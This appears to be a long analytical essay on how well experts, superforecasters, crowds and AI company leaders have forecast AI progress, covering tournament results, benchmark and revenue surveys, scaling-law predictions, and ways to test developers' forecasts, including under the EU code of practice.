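The best-known evidence that forecasters underestimate AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's questions had settled by mid-2025. Four of these questions concerned the AI results discussed in the previous section: scores on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, and a gold-medal performance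 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave these four results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

These figures look terrible if we imagine that a perfect forecaster would have scored 100%, but that is probably the wrong standard. Forecasting Research Institute describes them as the probabilities assigned to "the achieved outcomes". For a test score, this most likely means the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one. A calibrated forecaster's results fall evenly across her percentiles, so over many questions this number should average 50%. (If it meant the probability of a narrow range around the result, there would be no natural standard, because a narrower range always gets a lower probability.)

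Under the first reading, the superforecasters still did badly. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about once in a thousand times. The evidence against the experts is much weaker, since a calibrated forecaster would average as low as their 24.6% about once in 26 times. All four outcomes depended on the general pace of AI progress, so both results are less surprising than they would be if the outcomes were independent, and the experts' average could well be bad luck.

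The experts' more accurate AI forecasts may not reflect a better understanding of AI either. They also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, and were less accurate as a result. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts predicted that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured directly from the air, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have had the same pattern of success and failure as the experts.

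They may also have been better informed about Google's Minerva model, which raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50% at the end of June 2022. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was only 55%. Some of them had probably not heard about Minerva or had not had time to account for it, and they raised their forecasts later.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters were no more accurate than a forecast of no change or an extrapolation of the current trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend extrapolation.

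This result doesn't mean that a trend rule would have beaten people at forecasting AI progress. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, such as the use of nuclear or biological weapons, or about quantities that change slowly. "No change" is a strong baseline for such questions, but it would have been a very poor one for AI benchmarks. To learn whether the participants forecast AI progress better than a trend rule, we would need the comparison for the AI questions alone.

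Short-range accuracy in the tournament gave no reason to prefer one view of long-term risk over another. A more direct test is due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the experts will lead by more than three bits on the logarithmic score, although that would be only one outcome.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

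Every question in the AI Digest survey concerned the same date, the end of 2025, so the results can't be skewed by counting fast developments before slow ones have had time to appear. AI Digest recruited the 421 participants through X and its newsletter, and Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior people in AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. That made them much more bullish than most researchers, so a finding that they underestimated progress would be more telling than the same finding about the public.

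The table gives the median forecasts, the results, and the share of participants' 80% intervals that contained each result. The starting values for SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and FrontierMath include scores from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning engineering problems on which a strong human solution scores 1. Cybench consists of cybersecurity competition tasks, and OSWorld tests simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document.

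| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
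| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The four benchmarks scored in percentages are easier to compare in log-odds, because percentage points understate gains near 100%.

| Benchmark | Expected gain | Actual gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.06 | 0.51 | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 1.11 | 2.14 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 1.53 | 2.10 | +0.57 |
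| FrontierMath | 0.75 | 0.78 | +0.03 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.38 | +0.27 |

The crowd's average absolute error was 0.54. Predicting no change from the scores after o3 would have given an average error of 1.38, so the crowd's error was about 60% smaller. On average, the crowd predicted 80% of the progress that occurred. It also had some idea of which benchmarks would improve most, since predicting the same gain of 1.11 for all four would have given an average error of 0.74.

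"No change" is a weak baseline because AI benchmark scores rise every year. Extrapolating the trend would be a fairer comparison, but FrontierMath was about a month old when o3 came out and had no trend to extend. On SWE-bench Verified, the crowd expected twice the actual gain, and even "no change" was slightly closer. Some participants reasoned that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores start to climb and that many AI companies were working to raise this score. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is puzzled that the score didn't get closer to 90%. A possible explanation is that, in Epoch AI's own runs, all the models tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, less than the crowd predicted for the best single model.

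The almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. People who answered before o3 were about 30% too low, those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high, and the combined median happened to fall between them. The starting value is also doubtful, because the 24% came from OpenAI's tests and the final result came from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's highest figure for o3 was close to 18.7%, which would have made the gain 1.09 rather than 0.78.

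The benchmark forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test. Of the few dozen participants who explained their answers, some seem to have relied on a feeling that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because doing so would attract scrutiny.

Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, and only 57.7% of the 80% intervals contained it. About half of the median forecast's error, on a logarithmic scale, came from a starting value that was too low because it used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, and applying the median participant's growth rate to it would have given a forecast of about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold from the corrected value. Some participants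 may have confused annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) with the total for the year, but Epoch AI thinks this was rare, because only two of the 33 written explanations clearly referred to the full year.

By contrast, participants overestimated the rise in public concern. They expected it to rise about fivefold, but it rose by about half, so a forecast of no change would have been far more accurate.

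Over all seven questions, 77.5% of the intervals contained the results, which is close to the intended 80%. That's encouraging, although seven outcomes from one year can't establish calibration, and the people who added intervals may have been more careful than those who didn't. (Epoch AI later revised the OSWorld result upwards from 66.3%, which may have changed its share.)

Views about the long run made little difference to accuracy. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts but scored slightly worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third. She reports on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, predicting only $17 billion. Her errors seem to have changed direction, since she had the impression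 that in earlier years she underestimated benchmarks and overestimated AI's usefulness.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Digest survey ran once a year with volunteers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a monthly panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people give probabilities on dozens of questions, researchers should eventually be able to test the forecasts for calibration, discrimination and efficiency. So far few of the questions have settled, and the early evidence is mostly about bias.

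That evidence suggests that forecasters underestimated AI progress. In the first rounds, 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected AI to have saturated FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which he says was higher than most. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark between those dates, but the correction probably explains at most a small part of the increase.

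The median expert surveyed in late 2025 expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to reach 33% at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score shortly after the survey closed, about five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The jump was smaller than it looks, however. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each. The median expert's forecast for 2026 was 14%, and a model with a 14% chance of solving each problem will solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question also asks for the best result by any model on any quarter's problems, which gives many chances for a lucky score. The experts should have raised their forecasts to allow for this, but their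 error may reflect their understanding of a small, noisy test as much as their expectations for AI.

Superforecasters, experts and the public all gave median forecasts between 3 and 3.5 hours for the 80% task time horizon at the end of 2026. A model had already entered that range before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, and this question will be more revealing. The medians were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

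METR estimated recent growth at a factor of six in nine months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would grow from about three hours to eight, a factor of 2.6, by about five months after May 2026. All three groups must therefore either expect a sharp slowdown or not have looked at the trend. The forecasts and the trend are so far apart that a single result would be strong evidence of which was better.

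The same answers suggest that superforecasters are not always the most cautious group. In May 2026 they expected the eight-hour horizon two years earlier than experts did. Their views on AI's likely impact had also shifted more. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated that impact in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 levels on the ten-level scale and experts by 0.20.

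Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. According to Todd, they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, and the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. He also reports that most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. The share had been about 4.1% in late 2024, so the typical forecast was for almost no change.

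### A vote share is not a probability

Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at that date, as the best match for reality. The average expert said 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. These numbers are among the panel's most widely quoted results. The institute first presented them as the chances of the scenarios, although the question hadn't asked for probabilities.

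*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a forum post from November 2025, explains why the panel's scenario percentages can't be read as probabilities. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, and so should someone who thinks 30% is only slightly more likely than not. Similarly, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may give her a 90% chance of winning.

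The institute changed the report's wording in response. One of its researchers defended the design because a vote at the end of 2030 gives the organisers something definite to reward, much as reciprocal scoring does. This is a fair defence of the question, but the answers can't show whether the panellists' probabilities were calibrated, because they never stated any. In 2030 we'll be able to compare the predicted vote shares with the real ones, but this will only show whether panellists expected too many votes for fast or slow progress.

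The post also objects that the slow scenario was too fast. It included AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, along with household robots that could make coffee and load some dishwashers. The question had no option for stagnation, so the descriptions may have pulled people's expectations upwards. The researcher replied that "best matching" covers anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Both sides could be right, since people who disagree about what AI can do today will read the same description differently. Measuring how much the wording matters would require a second version of the question with a slower scenario.

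### Forecasts decades ahead

In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. Todd cites this as a very large underestimate of AI progress, because OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the Millennium list. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

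The claim may well be correct, but mathematicians could take years to validate it, so the question hasn't settled. Even if it settles as a yes, we can't tell from the 2054 median alone how surprised the researchers should be. If they thought the solution was equally likely to come at any time, that median implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. Of the events a calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance, about one in 25 will happen. More than a thousand people answered the survey, but they were all forecasting the same event, so the large sample doesn't make an early solution stronger evidence of bias.

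The survey can show what researchers believed and how much their answers depended on the wording. So far it provides little evidence about calibration, because its most important questions concern dates decades away, and the first questions to resolve will be those on which AI progressed quickly.

### AI 2027 and the speed of progress

The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 can be checked sooner, because it describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research. According to Todd, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario, which leaves them about two to five months behind it after 17 months. He considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It was also one of the few that predicted faster progress than actually occurred.

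The people who wrote the scenario also estimated the pace, and they had to decide which developments to include and how to weight them. The scenario describes what they thought was the most likely course of events, which was faster than their median expectation, so a pace below 100% doesn't show that their probabilities were biased. A single scenario without probabilities can't be tested for calibration.

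Even this scenario, which expected too much progress on capability milestones, underestimated revenue. It put the leading AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

### When AI helped less than people expected

The clearest case of people expecting too much of AI is an experiment METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 programming tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, while economists and machine-learning experts predicted reductions of 39% and 38%. The developers actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards, they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

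The trial tested forecasts of one number in one setting, so it provides little evidence about anyone's calibration. But it shows that people who use AI every day can be wrong about whether it helps or hinders them, even in hindsight. That is a problem for any forecast that relies on users' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR got different results in a follow-up with newer tools. Developers who had taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers needed 4% less. Both margins of error included zero, and METR considered the estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. If those developers were the ones AI helped most, the true benefit was larger. The original forecasts were wrong about the tools METR asked about, though they may have been roughly right about the newer ones.

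### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

In October 2026, Todd argued that over the previous 18 months almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies had underestimated how fast AI would progress. The evidence on benchmark scores and company revenue mostly supports him. It includes forecasts by experts, superforecasters, the public and Todd himself, and some of the errors were very large.

His tally favours this conclusion, though, because several of his examples are forecasts of a record score or of revenue at the end of 2026. In October we can already tell if such a forecast was too low, since a record can't fall, but we can't yet tell if it was too high. Todd acknowledges that his own prediction that AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion may turn out to be an overestimate, but it can't count as one until January.

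The 2025 survey is fairer in this respect because all of its questions had the same deadline. The median was too low on five of its seven numerical questions and too high on two. Two of the five underestimates were tiny. If errors in either direction were equally likely, five or more underestimates would occur 23% of the time. The sizes of the errors support Todd more than this count does, since revenue and Cybench were far above the forecasts, although public concern was far below its forecast.

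Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how hard it is to judge the pace of AI progress partway through a year. In January she gave AI an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by December, and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In August she reviewed these forecasts with the help of two AI models and concluded that progress was 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had clearly managed two of the tasks: finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. She thought it could probably make a simple visual novel and had produced publishable mathematics in spirit, though not yet a well-written paper, but it was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

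Her probabilities imply that AI should manage five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. About 60% of the period had passed, so at a steady pace we'd expect three by then. She found between two and four, so the count by itself fits her original forecasts rather well, unless she expected most of the progress to come late in the year. She may still be right that mathematics is far ahead, but one very fast area doesn't show that AI in general is far ahead.

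Todd says his early forecasts were too low mainly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. This could have been reasonable if both trends were equally likely to continue. His forecasts would then have been too low if the faster trend lasted, as it did, and too high if the slower one resumed. If other forecasters reasoned the same way, their benchmark and revenue forecasts could all have been wrong for the same reason.

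Todd also admits to an avoidable mistake. He hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, the two gains are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. Anyone who extrapolates from low scores in percentage points will therefore underestimate later scores, even if the trend doesn't speed up. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

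The bias in AI forecasts has not been stable, so it would be risky to move every forecast earlier now. Metaculus users may have expected too much progress before 2021, and Hypermind's crowd expected far too little in 2022. In 2023, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were about right on the same two benchmarks. Cotra's forecasts were too high on most benchmarks in 2025, and she thinks her forecasts for 2026 have been too low.

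Forecasters underestimated test scores, but not every other measure of AI progress and its effects. They overestimated the growth of computing power on the Metaculus questions, the robustness of image recognition in 2022, public concern about AI in 2025, and how much the tools of early 2025 would help developers. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Raising those forecasts to correct for the underestimate on FrontierMath would have made them worse.

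## How can AI developers' forecasts about their own systems be tested?

AI developers know things that outside forecasters have to guess, such as how much computing power the next model will get and how well its small trial versions did, so they ought to forecast their own systems better than a panel or crowd. It is hard to check whether they do, partly because people use "forecast" for three things: calculations that engineers make before a large training run, predictions that company leaders make in public, and company goals with a date attached.

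### Predicting a large model from small ones

Training a leading model costs too much to do repeatedly, so developers train small versions and extrapolate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known example. OpenAI first predicted the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, by fitting a curve to the losses of smaller models:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

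C is the computing power used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however large the model became.

In an invented example, three small runs use a hundred-millionth, a millionth and a ten-thousandth of the full model's computing power, and their losses are 3.4, 2.2 and 1.6. The first hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 1.2 and the second by 0.6. If the improvement keeps halving, the next two increases should lower the loss by 0.3 and 0.15, giving the full model a loss of 1.15. But if poor training settings had raised the third loss to 1.65, the same calculation would give 1.28, so an error of 0.05 in one small run would have caused an error of 0.13 in the forecast.

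OpenAI made its loss prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, using models with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power, and the prediction was very accurate. It then tried to predict something closer to a capability, the model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The formula was

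−average of log(pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

OpenAI registered these predictions before training ended. It published a graph for one group of problems, where the prediction was very close, and reported that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

Unlike most developers' forecasts, this forecast could have failed. But OpenAI gave no intervals, so we can't assess its calibration, and the six groups of problems came from one test of one model, so their outcomes are closely related. The method also needs problems that every small model solves at least occasionally. It therefore can't predict skills that small models lack altogether, which are the skills people most want to know about in advance. OpenAI planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future training runs and hoped other developers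 would do the same. A public register of these predictions could by now hold enough of them to score.

### Do test scores scale as predictably as loss?

Recent studies disagree about how far the method extends. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined data on 46 tests and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a usable trend. Small changes in the set-up could also affect whether a clean trend appeared. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one research group's models followed a clean trend and another's did not, although the groups' set-ups differed only in details such as the number of answer choices.

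*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reports much better results with the same kind of formula that OpenAI had used. The team fitted the formula to their smaller training runs and predicted the scores of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points.

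The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The Apple team extrapolated by a factor of 6.7, much less than OpenAI's factor of 1,000. It also kept its training method fixed, chose popular benchmarks, and fitted the curve without runs that scored less than five points above chance. The average error also doesn't show how hard each prediction was. On SciQ, a science test, the error was half a point, but the large models scored about 93%, so there was little room to be wrong. On LBPP, a programming test where they scored about 11%, an error of 1.5 points was 13% of the score. To know how informative the forecasts were, we'd need to compare them with a forecast of "no change".

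Poor training settings may explain some of the failures. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They couldn't see any trend in the loss when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones: about 8% of random combinations came close to the best result for the smallest models, compared with 28% for models with 134 million parameters. They warn that even with good settings, small errors compound when someone extrapolates the loss.

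A developer that can afford hundreds of small runs therefore has an advantage over outsiders. But these formulas cover only a model's initial training. Todd lists three other drivers of recent progress: reinforcement learning, more computing power used when the model answers, and software that lets it work as an agent. The formulas also predict what a given amount of computing power will achieve but not when the developer will use it, so a good record of predicting with them is weak evidence for anyone's forecast of when AGI will arrive.

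### Ninety percent of the code

Company leaders do give dates for their forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations on March 10, 2025, that "we are not far from the world" in which AI is writing "90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months, although programmers would still decide what the software should do.

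The deadline was September 10, 2025, but it isn't clear what "the code" meant. Fortune (2025) took it to mean all the code produced. Nobody counts the world's code, so that version of the forecast can't be tested precisely. Companies can count their own, but a figure that Anthropic or Google publishes for its own code is weak evidence about everyone else's. The figure would also have to cover September 2025, not a later month.

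Even within one company, the share of code written by AI can mislead. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day by hand, then starts using an AI tool to produce another 900 lines a day of throwaway scripts that nobody would otherwise have written. AI now writes 90% of her code, though she still writes as much by hand as before.

Mark Zuckerberg made a more careful prediction the same year. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for certain projects inside Meta, and said he didn't mean autocomplete. An auditor with access to Meta's records could check whether he was right.

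Two outside graders count Amodei's prediction as a miss. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor marks it false "in the relevant sense", because she doesn't consider the number of lines of code a relevant measure. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also lists it as missed. Amodei didn't limit his prediction to Anthropic's own code, though a version that did might deserve a different verdict.

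### Were the leaders right but early?

By September 2026, the Ledger had settled five of its eleven predictions, one as a hit and four as misses. Three of the misses came from company leaders: Amodei's prediction, Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the AI companies, made the hit, a bet on a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal.

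Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025 and marked only one fully correct, Gary Marcus's prediction that AI would fail most of a list of hard tasks. But both the Ledger and Taylor's collection favour striking claims. The Ledger selects the "loudest" predictions, and Taylor points out that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. We therefore can't use these samples to estimate how often leaders are wrong in general.

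Todd is less critical and thinks leaders were only a little too optimistic. He says anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That error is small compared with those of the expert panels. Amodei made a similar claim about his own forecasts in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two.

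Some developers' forecasts have been accurate or even too cautious. In 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. If its September 2026 claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, significant discoveries began earlier than it forecast. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work autonomously for eight hours by mid-2026. He was right if a 50% success rate is enough, since the time horizon at that rate had reached about 12 hours by then. At an 80% success rate, it was still only about three hours in May.

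However, "right but early" is hard to test without a limit on how early a forecast can be and still count as right. Todd's rule could mean that events take up to three times as long as leaders say, or that they come up to a year late. For Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, a one-year delay would set the latest date at early 2028, while tripling the wait would set it at 2030 or 2031, by which time many outsiders also expect very capable systems. A six-month prediction can't be used to distinguish the two versions of the rule, because both allow up to 18 months.

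The leaders' own dates also vary. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei as saying in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027". At the Council on Foreign Relations that March, he said with 70% or 80% confidence that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners, able to do anything a person can do on a computer, would arrive in two, three or "maybe four" years. The March forecast, which extends to 2029, is better because it includes a rough probability, but someone defending or attacking his record can cite either one.

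A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that company leaders' statements are weak evidence because their incentives are so strong. The reader also recalls that, on an earlier podcast with Patel, Amodei predicted something much like AGI within two to three years. That period has now passed, and whether today's systems qualify depends on the definition. But we can't tell from the leaders' incentives how far to correct their dates. The reader recommends relying on outside experts and superforecasters instead, but they have a record of underestimating AI progress on benchmarks.

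### Was the research intern a forecast?

According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman in October 2025 gave deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. The Information described the same dates as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, but OpenAI calls them goals.

A developer's goals are harder to score than its forecasts. A company can sensibly set a goal that it has only a 50% chance of meeting, because an easy goal wouldn't motivate its staff. It then directs staff and computing power towards the goal, so success may reflect effort more than foresight. To turn the goal into a testable forecast, the company has to state how likely it thinks it is to succeed.

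OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on September 6 that the company had an automated research intern "according to our measurements". OpenAI defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how many of these longer tasks the system must be able to do, how often it must succeed or how much help it may have.

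OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a good deal of evidence, including some that counts against a generous reading. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labour. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, according to an AI classifier. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, much less than "a few days", needed at least one human intervention. As eWeek notes, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The success rates also exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could make agents look better if failures are harder to recognise than successes.

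OpenAI set the goal, chose the measurements and announced the verdict itself, which weakens the test even though an outside grader might well have agreed. For the March 2028 forecast, OpenAI could agree now on a set of research problems, a limit on human interventions and an independent judge. It should also say what happens to the forecast if it pauses work for safety reasons, as it did in 2026 when it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. If OpenAI missed the date after a long pause, we would learn little about whether it had understood the technology.

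### When a biased date is rational

A leader who keeps announcing dates that are too early need not be misjudging the technology. Suppose that each month by which her date is too late costs her three units, in lost investors and recruits, and each month by which it is too early costs one unit, in embarrassment. If she moves her date a month later, she loses three units if the milestone has already happened by then and saves one unit if it hasn't. Let F be the probability, in her own opinion, that the milestone happens before the announced date. She has found the best date when

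3F = 1 − F

so F is one quarter. She announces a date by which she thinks the milestone has only a 25% chance of happening, and three-quarters of her milestones arrive later than she said. A safety team could show the same bias for a better reason, because preparing for a danger too late may do more harm than preparing too soon.

If a leader thinks a milestone has the same chance of arriving each month until it does, her announcement of "six months" means that her median is about 14 months, which fits Todd's range of six to 18 months. But the same assumption implies that 42% of her milestones will take longer than 18 months, so we would need to track the late milestones to find out whether it explains the leaders' record.

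In 2005, the economists Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann published a way to test a forecaster whose costs we don't know. Let e be the actual date minus the announced date. They assume that her loss is

[α + (1 − 2α) × 1{e < 0}] × |e|ᵖ

Here 1{e < 0} is 1 if the milestone came before the announced date and 0 otherwise. When p is 1, a date that is too early costs α per month and a date that is too late costs 1 − α, so the leader in the example has an α of one quarter. When p is 2, the cost grows with the square of the error. If she uses her information well, then for any fact x that she knew at the time,

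E[x × (1{e < 0} − α) × |e|ᵖ⁻¹] = 0

When p = 1, the last factor disappears, and milestones should arrive before their announced dates with probability α, regardless of what she knew. We estimate α from her forecasts and check whether a single value fits every fact we test. We need at least one fact besides the overall frequency, because we can always choose a value of α that matches that frequency.

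Suppose she has made 40 predictions, half after six months of fast progress and half after six months of slow progress. Ten of the first group (50%) come true before the announced date, but only two of the second (10%). The overall rate of 12 in 40 gives an α of 0.3, which suggests that dates that are too late are a little over twice as bad for her as dates that are too early. That could explain why her dates are usually too early, but not why they are too early so much more often after slow progress. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so she seems to have ignored the slowdown.

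With p = 1, the test depends only on whether each AI milestone happened by its announced date, so we can run it without waiting for the late ones.

The test also assumes that a leader's incentives stay constant, which is a bigger problem. A leader who exaggerates only before fundraising rounds would fail even if she used her information perfectly. There are also too few public predictions to test most leaders. For example, only one of Amodei's predictions in the Ledger has been resolved. Passing the test would show only that a leader's dates suit her own purposes, so someone planning a power station or a safety law would still have to convert those dates into median estimates.

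### What the EU asks developers to forecast

Developers also have to make forecasts that few people see. Companies can choose to follow the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that do must define measurable tiers of capability for each major risk, including at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and combined forecasts from several companies. Companies must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

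METR (2025) drafted a sample safety framework, based mainly on the code, with a separate section for these estimates. The code also requires a shorter-range forecast when a company releases a model. The company must describe in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how the capabilities of future versions may differ.

Some of the procedures needed to test these forecasts already exist. The company must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it, and must log and date every change. It reviews the framework at least once a year after releasing a model. If the estimates change, the AI Office could check whether earlier revisions predict later ones, years before anyone knows the outcomes.

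Under the rules, the yearly review covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, but there is no explicit requirement to compare the company's old estimates with what happened. The rules on safety margins come closest to requiring scoring, because under them companies must take into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A range of dates alone isn't enough for a calibration test either, because the company doesn't have to say how likely the outcome is to fall inside it. Public examples of a developer publishing such an estimate and later scoring it are hard to find.

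With a small change, the AI Office could make developers' forecasts much easier to test. It could ask each company for the probability that it will reach the next tier within 6, 12 and 24 months, score the answers, and publish averages that reveal no trade secrets. It could also compare the answers with what the company's leaders say in public. If a company tells investors that a capability is a year away and tells regulators that it is four years away, the company is not aiming solely for accuracy in at least one of those forecasts.

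### A fair test of inside knowledge

A fair test would start with developers submitting probability forecasts to a third party, such as the AI Office or an independent evaluator, before each large training run. Publishing a cryptographic hash of each forecast would prove that nobody had edited it later, but a company could still submit twelve forecasts, each naming a different month, and reveal only the one that came true. The third party therefore has to know how many forecasts there are and publish all the results.

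Developers should specify in each forecast the test, the success rate, the amount of computing power, and whether an unreleased model counts. They may have a model for months before the public does, so an outside grader would need access to it, or at least to records that show when it first reached the required score. The grader shouldn't depend on the developer for money.

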